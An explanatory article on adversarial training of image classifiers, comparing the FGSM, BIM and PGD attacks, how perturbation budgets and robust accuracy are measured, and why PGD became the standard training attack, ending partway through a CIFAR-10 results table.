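# Projected gradient descent as the attack for adversarial training, and how the strength and efficiency of attacks are measured

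## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to withstand small changes to its inputs that are designed to cause errors. During training, an algorithm called the attack alters each input to cause an error, and the classifier learns to label the altered input correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up the change over several small steps. Two closely related attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is nearly the same as PGD and has a reputation for efficiency. Whether PGD and BIM deserve their reputations depends largely on the purpose of the attack.

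An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier assign a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, labelled several of their altered pictures "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

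Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every image, while Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why a tiny change in the right direction can matter so much. The model's output is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. Random changes, by contrast, mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave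 linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and they changed the label that GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, gave to an image by moving each pixel value by 0.007. The explanation remains open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe the geometric reasons as mysterious, and propose that the set of images a network confidently assigns to any one class fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it.

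### The threat model and the budget

A claim of robustness is hard to test without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

In most of this literature, the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack), though some attackers want a particular one. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, which show for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The assumption is also practical, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows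 less, while the reverse does not hold.

Capability is where the perturbation budget ε comes in. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual pixel values. A norm turns that list into a single size, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Two norms matter here:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

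The most common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. Some papers leave out the division and write the same budget as ε = 8.

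A value of ε is close to meaningless without its norm. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can change every value in the image by up to ε, whereas under ℓ2 all the values share one budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could make that faint change everywhere, or could switch three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the image alone.

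Neither norm measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They use it because it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim, and because a model that fails against these restricted changes will almost certainly fail against the less restricted ones available to a real attacker. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could identify what it originally showed.

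### Training as a game of two halves

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training the form in which most people now know it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over the data.

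The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that most increases the current model's loss on a given input. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on these worst cases. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the attack runs against the current model, and the training algorithm then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. The attack on the next batch runs against the updated model.

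The inner half of adversarial training, the search for harmful perturbations, is worth the computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version of the method, using FGSM on MNIST. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. When they instead trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, the error stayed at 86.2%. The random changes were as large as the adversarial ones but were rarely in a harmful direction.

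If the inner maximisation were exact, a very small value of the objective would guarantee that no permitted perturbation could produce a high loss. Real attacks only approximate the maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the model becomes robust, or because adversarial examples remain but become harder for the attack to find. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss the attack finds. One cause of obscurity is gradient masking, where the gradients stop being informative.

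### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, evaluators would measure true robust accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Testing every perturbation is infeasible, because with 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 values, a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, describe the exact check as computationally intractable in general, so evaluators use attacks instead.

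An attack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy on a test set but cannot underestimate it. Any misclassified image it finds within the perturbation budget can be checked, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose a model classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 370 of those. Robust accuracy under this attack is 50%. The true figure cannot be higher, but it could be 45% or 10%, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for the other 500 images. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about attacks that paraphrase text, where a failed search rules out only the paraphrases that were tried.

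Stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy for one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

The gap between this upper bound and the true value is usually unknown, but it can be computed for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote networks as systems of linear constraints, with a binary variable for each unit that might be either on or off. Given enough time, a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The table shows their results, converted from error rates to accuracies, for one small MNIST architecture tested at four ℓ∞ budgets, with a separately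 trained network for each.

| Budget ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy is close to the true value at the small budget and almost ten points too high at the large one. The networks differ as well as the budgets, so the increase in error is not purely an effect of ε. The error was much smaller for a larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, where Tjeng and colleagues bounded the true robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71% and PGD gave 23.48%.

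The error can be far larger when a defence happens to resist the attack its evaluators chose. Uesato and colleagues re-tested PixelDefend, which had scored 75% on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, and found that it scored below 10% under a stronger attack. An attack can even rank two models in the wrong order, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compared networks whose weights take only two values and found that training with larger perturbations could raise the accuracy a solver could prove while lowering the accuracy under PGD.

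### What "the best attack" can mean

Someone who calls an attack the best may be claiming any of these:

- it reaches the highest loss within a given budget;
- it gives the lowest robust accuracy on a given model;
- it produces the most robust model when a developer trains against it;
- it achieves a given result at the lowest cost.

An attack is stronger if it produces higher loss or lower robust accuracy, and better suited to training if it produces a more robust model. It is more efficient if it achieves the same result with less computation, so a claim about efficiency must specify that result. PGD could be the right attack to train against even if BIM is more efficient, and evidence for either claim provides little support for the other.

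A perturbation that leaves the model's prediction correct can have a higher loss than one that makes it wrong. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Suppose a model with three labels classifies a picture of a cat. One perturbation leaves cat at 0.40 and the other two labels at 0.30 each. The prediction is still "cat", with a loss of 0.92. Another perturbation gives cat 0.45 and dog 0.55, which is an error, but the loss is 0.80. An attack that keeps the perturbation with the higher loss would discard the one that causes the error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the general result that even a perfect maximiser of the loss can fail to produce an adversarial example, because the loss is only a stand-in for the error. With ten labels, this mismatch is possible only at losses between about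 0.69 and 2.30, because the prediction is always correct when p is above 0.5 and always wrong when p is below 0.1.

An attack's strength also depends on the model it targets. Carlini and colleagues warn that there is "no universally strongest attack", because each attack makes assumptions that may suit one model and fail on another. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that, on one adversarially trained MNIST model, PGD's upper bound was more than 22 percentage points looser than the bound from an attack that uses no gradients.

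The strongest attack may not be the best one to train against, even though the inner maximisation seems to require it. Mądry and colleagues found that low-capacity networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes an attack that deliberately stops short of the highest loss. Once a perturbation has caused an error by a small margin, the method stops raising the loss and looks for the mildest perturbation that still causes the error. Carlini and colleagues note that the attack used in training is also a poor test of the resulting model, because the model has adapted to that attack in particular.

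An attack can become more efficient without becoming stronger. PGD with a constant step size often starts to cycle through the same few points when it cannot break an image, and Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as it revisits one. Their version gives the same result as ordinary PGD on every image, with up to 96% less computation. The definition of robustness also doesn't include the time an attack takes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) concludes that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten seconds to break instead of one.

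## How FGSM, BIM and PGD work

FGSM, BIM and PGD all change an image in a direction that should increase the model's loss. They find that direction by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number for each colour value in the image, positive where the attack should raise the value and negative where it should lower it. The model's parameters stay fixed during the attack, whereas ordinary training uses a gradient to adjust them and reduce the loss.

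Each gradient takes a forward pass through the model to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute how the loss changes with each value in the image. FGSM computes one gradient, while BIM and PGD compute a new one at every step.

### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014. Its update rule is:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient. The sign function replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1, so every value in the image moves by exactly ε. If the budget is 8/255 and the gradient is 0.02 for one value and −0.0001 for another, FGSM raises the first value by 8 levels and lowers the second by 8, even though the second has 1/200 as much effect on the loss.

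Moving every value by the full amount is the best choice when the loss is linear. Close to x, a perturbation δ changes the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient. The ℓ∞ norm limits each δᵢ separately, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant, the fast gradient value method, that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this leaves most of the allowed change unused, because values with small gradients barely move.

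The rule can also produce impossible pixel values. A value of 250 raised by 8 levels would be 258, so in practice the attack clips it to 255.

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the FGSM versions at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, however, the gradient changes as the image changes. A direction that increases the loss at x may reduce it farther away, and FGSM cannot correct for this because it computes the gradient only once.

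### BIM: several smaller steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM while testing whether adversarial images still cause errors when a classifier sees them printed on paper, through a phone camera. BIM repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

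The clipping enforces two limits at once. For pixel values between 0 and 255, Kurakin and colleagues define it as:

Clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

The inner part raises any value below 0 or below x − ε, and the outer part lowers any value above 255 or above x + ε. Both budget limits depend on the original image x rather than the latest version xₜ, so the perturbation stays within ε however many steps the attack takes.

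Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. BIM caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels.

### PGD: the same steps from a random start

Mądry and colleagues formulated the attack as projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation within limits. The name refers to descent because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. In the version they used for training, the attack begins at a random point within the budget:

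x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn at random between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping each value separately, exactly as BIM does. (Mądry and colleagues' printed formula has the gradient at x instead of xₜ. Taken literally, it would push every step in the same direction and usually end at the FGSM result.)

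Under the ℓ2 norm, PGD usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and projection scales any perturbation that exceeds the budget down to the budget without changing its direction. With a budget of 0.25, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, so projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2). The attack still has to clip the image to valid pixel values.

BIM always starts from the original image, so running it again with the same settings normally gives the same result. PGD can start from a new random point each time. Each additional run is called a restart, and the attack keeps the best result for each input across the runs.

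The random start adds almost no computation, since it only requires drawing random numbers. Ten steps of BIM and ten steps of PGD both take ten forward and ten backward passes. With restarts, the computation grows with the number of runs, so five runs of ten steps take as much as one run of fifty. Mądry and colleagues used a single run per batch during training, but each image still got a new random start every time training went through the data.

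### Two names for nearly the same attack

The usual distinction is that BIM starts at the original image and PGD starts at a random point, but papers and software don't apply it consistently. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially projected gradient descent", which makes BIM a form of PGD. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) instead describes Mądry's attack as BIM from randomly chosen starting points. In CleverHans, the software library that the report documents, a single class implements both attacks, and the random-start setting determines which one runs.

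Other sources distinguish PGD from BIM differently. *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes PGD as having more iterations as well as randomisation. For another attack library, Foolbox, the documentation of an older version (*Gradient-based attacks*) lists a "PGD" with no random start. By default it differs from Foolbox's BIM only in the number and size of its steps, and PGD with a random start has a separate name. A tutorial for a third library, SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, also runs PGD without the random start, which makes it BIM under the usual distinction.

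The table gives the settings for the ℓ∞ versions. They are defaults, except for SecML-Torch, where they come from the tutorial's example.

| Library and attack | Steps | Step size α | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, older version, BIM | 10 | ε/6 | No |
| Foolbox, older version, PGD | 40 | ε/30 | No |
| Foolbox, current version, BIM | 10 | ε/5 | No |
| Foolbox, current version, PGD | 40 | ε/30 | Yes |
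| Torchattacks, BIM | 10 | ε/4 | No |
| Torchattacks, PGD | 10 | ε/4 | Yes |
| SecML-Torch, PGD | 5 | ε/5 | No |

Comparing BIM and PGD with the Torchattacks defaults measures the effect of the random start. The current Foolbox defaults also give PGD four times as many steps as BIM, so if PGD produces lower robust accuracy, the extra steps may be the reason. If BIM appears more efficient, that may only mean that PGD's last thirty steps added little. Papernot and colleagues recommend reporting the library version and every attack setting along with the attack's name.

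Uncontrolled settings can also produce rankings that are hard to explain. Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, attacked models that predict or classify sequences such as hourly temperatures. They concluded that FGSM was the strongest of the three attacks and BIM the weakest, and suggested that BIM did poorly because it starts from the original input. FGSM starts there too, so the starting point can't explain the gap between them. The gap more likely arose because Galib and Bashyal tuned the budget, step size and number of steps separately for different attacks and models.

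The ranking of BIM and PGD also changes with the dataset. For one type of network, the error in predicting electricity consumption rose from 0.02 to 0.25 under PGD but only to 0.09 under BIM. The error in predicting temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.07 under PGD and to 0.09 under BIM. These results are weak evidence about BIM and PGD in general.

### An example with two variables

Even with identical settings, the starting point can decide which attack does better. Consider an input with only two values, where the attacker may change each by up to 0.3. Suppose the loss, measured relative to the original input, is:

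L = δ₁ + 4·δ₂·(0.15 − δ₁)

The gradient is 1 − 4δ₂ for the first value and 0.6 − 4δ₁ for the second, so the best direction for each value depends on the other, as it often does in a neural network.

At the original input, both changes are zero and the gradient is (1, 0.6). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves in one step to (0.3, 0.3). If the loss were linear, it would rise to 0.48. The true loss is only 0.12, because raising both values together cancels part of the gain.

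BIM with α = 0.1 starts in the same direction but corrects itself after two steps:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1.0, 0.6) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | (0.6, −0.6) |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | (1.0, −0.6) |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.36 | (1.4, −0.6) |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.42 | (1.8, −0.6) |
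| 7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.48 | (2.2, −0.6) |

At step 2 the gradient for δ₂ turns negative, so the attack begins to lower δ₂. From step 4 onwards the gradient would push δ₁ above 0.3, but clipping keeps it at 0.3. After seven steps BIM reaches (0.3, −0.3), where the loss is 0.48, the highest for any permitted perturbation. The loss is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its maximum must lie at a corner of the permitted square, and the other three corners have losses of 0.24, 0.12 and −0.84.

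Suppose PGD uses the same step size but happens to start at (−0.2, 0.28). The gradient there is (−0.12, 1.4), so the first step lowers δ₁ to −0.3 and raises δ₂ to 0.38, and projection brings δ₂ back to 0.3. At (−0.3, 0.3) the gradient is (−0.2, 1.8). Both components point out of the permitted square, so projection returns every later step to this point. The loss there is 0.24, half the loss BIM reached.

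In this example, if the steps are very small, PGD ends at the poorer corner whenever δ₂ begins more than 0.1 above δ₁, which is the case for about 35% of the possible starting points. PGD with one random start can therefore do worse than BIM, though it can also do better on another loss where the path from the original input leads to the poorer corner.

Restarts help only if the attack keeps the best run. A second run from (0.1, −0.1) would reach the loss of 0.48 in four steps, but an attack that returned the last run or averaged the two could still report a lower loss. With very small steps, five independent runs would all end at the corner with the lower loss only about 0.5% of the time. Starting one of the runs from the original input ensures that PGD never does worse than BIM with the same settings.

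An evaluator must choose the attack's best run separately for each image in a test set. Suppose one run causes errors on images A and B and another causes errors on B and C. The model has failed on three images, but an evaluator who picked the single run with the lowest accuracy would count only two.

### Fitting the step size, the number of steps and the budget together

An attack that takes k steps of size α can change each pixel value by at most kα. If it starts from the original image, it needs kα to be at least ε to reach the edge of the budget. A random start may lie at the opposite edge, up to 2ε away. Any step in the wrong direction adds to the distance the attack must cover.

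If the steps are too small or too few, the attack stops before it has used its budget. In the two-variable example, seven BIM steps of 0.01 end at (0.07, 0.07) with a loss of about 0.09, worse than FGSM's 0.12. BIM would need about 60 steps of that size to reach the best corner. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method*, from another attack library, sets BIM's defaults to five steps of 0.1 for a budget of 0.3. Five such steps are more than enough to reach the edge in a straight line, but in the example BIM with these defaults stops at (0.3, −0.1) with a loss of 0.36, two steps short of the maximum.

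Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for a budget ε of 8 levels. A pixel that goes up for one step can still reach the lower limit in the remaining nine, but one that goes up for two steps can't. They chose the formula as a compromise between reaching the edge of the budget and keeping the amount of computation manageable.

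Mądry and colleagues gave the attack a little more room when they trained on CIFAR-10, with seven steps of 2 levels for a budget of 8. The steps total 14 levels, which is still less than the 16 between the two edges of the allowed range. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3, so the steps total 0.4 and the range is 0.6 wide. In both settings, a run that starts close to one edge can't reach the other.

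Steps that are too large can instead make the attack overshoot a good point repeatedly, first in one direction and then in the other. This happens because taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so each value moves by the full α even when a much smaller change would be best. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) prints the BIM rule with ε in place of α, which makes every step as large as the whole budget. In the two-variable example, that rule moves from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.3), where both gradients are negative, and then back to (0, 0). This cycle repeats indefinitely, so the attack returns the original input after any even number of steps.

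A more moderate step can get stuck in the same way. Starting from (0.12, 0.20) with α = 0.1, PGD alternates forever between that point and (0.22, 0.30), and the loss never rises above 0.144. With α = 0.02, it gets past the obstacle after two steps and reaches the best corner after 29. Smaller steps follow the loss more accurately but need more computation to cover the same distance, and how much accuracy the extra steps add depends on the model. Some later versions of PGD adjust α automatically during the run.

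The settings also need to change with the budget. Seven steps of 2/255 can move a value by at most 14/255 from where it started, which is more than a budget of 8/255 but less than one of 16/255. An evaluator who raises the budget without changing the other settings may therefore overestimate the model's robustness. The current version of Foolbox reduces this risk by defining the default step size as a fraction of ε.

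## Why PGD became the standard attack for training

Before PGD, the evidence favoured training on one-step attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, whereas earlier work on defences had used only small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial versions. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that picks the label the network gives the lowest probability and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that should make that label more likely.

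The table shows the share of test images that their networks classified correctly, with a budget of 8 levels for the attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| BIM | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| BIM aimed at the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Adversarial training almost removed the effect of one-step attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. It did not help against attacks with several steps, and accuracy under the basic iterative method (BIM) was slightly lower than without the training.

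Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on multi-step examples, but the networks did not become robust. The training also took a lot of computation and reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

Kurakin and colleagues also had reason to worry less about multi-step attacks, because the resulting examples were less likely to transfer to another model. An attacker who cannot read a model's parameters may rely on transfer, building adversarial examples on a different model and hoping they fool the target. In a test between two networks of the same design at a budget of 16 levels, 56% of successful FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for BIM aimed at the least likely label. The attacks that one-step training failed to stop were therefore less dangerous when used by such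 an attacker. Lower transfer rates give little protection under a white-box threat model, where the attacker can run BIM on the model itself.

### Many maxima with similar losses

Mądry and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about multi-step training a year later. Their argument begins with the inner maximisation, the search for the permitted perturbation that causes the highest loss.

An attack that follows the gradient may not find the highest loss, because the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, points from which no small permitted change raises the loss further. The attack stops at whichever one it reaches, even if another is much higher. In the two-variable example of the previous section, PGD could stop at a corner with half the highest loss. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by treating the loss as linear, which leads to FGSM.

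Mądry and colleagues measured how much the loss differs between local maxima. They ran PGD on five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, starting from 100,000 random points for each image and continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses clustered closely around a single value, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

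The runs reached many separate maxima with nearly equal loss. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, and the angles between them were close to 90°. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, two random perturbations are about 1.42 apart in the ℓ2 norm, while the largest permitted perturbation has a length of only 1.74. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

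Because PGD reached about the same loss wherever it started, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, would probably not find a significantly higher one. A network that resists PGD should then resist every first-order attack. They compared this standard of robustness with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it. Nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, so they regarded first-order attackers as a similarly natural class.

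The 100,000 starts are strong evidence that the choice of starting point matters little, but weaker evidence that no much higher maximum exists. The experiment would almost certainly have found such a maximum if one start in 10,000 led to it, but would have had about a 90% chance of missing it if only one in a million did. The region of starting points leading to such a maximum could still be wide, because an image has 3,072 values. A region that spans 99% of the permitted range for every value fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that other first-order attacks would also struggle to find them.

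The experiment also varied only the starting point. Every run used the cross-entropy loss and the same kind of step, but the conjecture covers attacks that change either. A higher cross-entropy does not always mean an error, so a first-order attack with a different loss could cause errors on images where PGD fails, without finding a maximum with higher cross-entropy.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) gives the conjecture some theoretical support in the simple case of two-layer networks. It concludes that PGD is trustworthy at the start of adversarial training. Later in training, the parameters no longer resemble the random values that the proof assumes, and the paper warns that PGD may converge more slowly or cycle.

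### Danskin's theorem

After the attack finds a perturbation, training still has to update the parameters. In practice, it uses the gradient of the loss on the perturbed image with respect to the parameters, treating the perturbation as fixed. But the worst perturbation depends on the parameters, so it changes when they do. An update might reduce the loss for the old perturbation while a different perturbation becomes just as harmful.

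Mądry and colleagues justified the usual procedure with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss with parameters θ and perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can reach:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

Suppose that g has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously, that S is closed and bounded, and that exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum. Then:

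∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

Training can therefore find the worst perturbation, δ*, hold it fixed and compute the gradient as usual. For a very small update, the resulting change in δ* makes no difference.

To see why, take the loss g = θδ − δ²/2, with one parameter θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.5. With δ fixed at that value, g rises by 0.5 per unit of θ. The exact worst-case loss, φ = θ²/2, has the same slope at θ = 0.5. The slopes match even though the worst perturbation moves with θ, because g is flat in δ at its peak. A small change in δ there barely changes g.

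Real networks break these assumptions in several ways. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks take up no volume, so training should almost never land exactly on one.

PGD also finds local maxima instead of the true maximum. One response is to apply the theorem to a smaller permitted set, in which the perturbation that PGD found is the worst one. This weakens the guarantee, because the update then reduces the loss only against an attacker confined to the smaller set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but says that adversarial training seems to work in practice.

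The requirement that there be only one worst perturbation caused the most trouble. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations reduces the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that the corollary is false.

A gradient step computed at a worst-case perturbation can increase the worst-case loss. Cevher gives a one-parameter example in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, where the loss is g = θδ and δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so the attack may return δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, so training lowers θ below zero. However small the step, the worst-case loss rises above zero because the attacker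 can switch to δ = −1.

The original proof correctly shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but wrongly assumes that a step in the opposite direction must lower it. That would be true of a smooth function, but |θ| has a kink at zero and rises in both directions.

In this example θ = 0 is already the best possible value, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, the same thing can happen where improvement is possible. Suppose that two perturbations, A and B, are equally harmful when the parameters u and v are both zero:

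- the loss under A is 1 + 2u + v;
- the loss under B is 1 − u + v.

If the attack returns A, the gradient of the loss is (2, 1), and an update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.1, so an attacker who can choose between them can now cause a higher loss than before. Lowering only v by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the general flaw as reliance on a single adversarial example, since reducing a model's sensitivity to one can increase its sensitivity to others.

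The two parts of the case for PGD are somewhat in tension, because the conjecture depends on many separate maxima with nearly the same loss, while the simple use of Danskin's theorem depends on there being only one. Near-ties are enough to cause trouble, because a training update has a finite size and can move the parameters past the point where another perturbation becomes the worst.

Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that accounts for more than one worst-case perturbation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 in networks with smooth units instead of ReLU and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network during training. In these networks, robustness rose faster early in training than with ordinary PGD training, and training was more stable. In networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still gave better results, and the researchers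 say current theory cannot explain why.

So the criticism removes a guarantee but does not show that PGD training fails in practice. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) also proved that alternating between attacking the model and updating it may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model where a robust solution exists. The case for training on PGD therefore has to rest on experiments.

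### The CIFAR-10 results

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a budget of 8 levels for the adversarial examples. The table gives each version's accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with the same budget for each attack.

| Training images | Unaltered test images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
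| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

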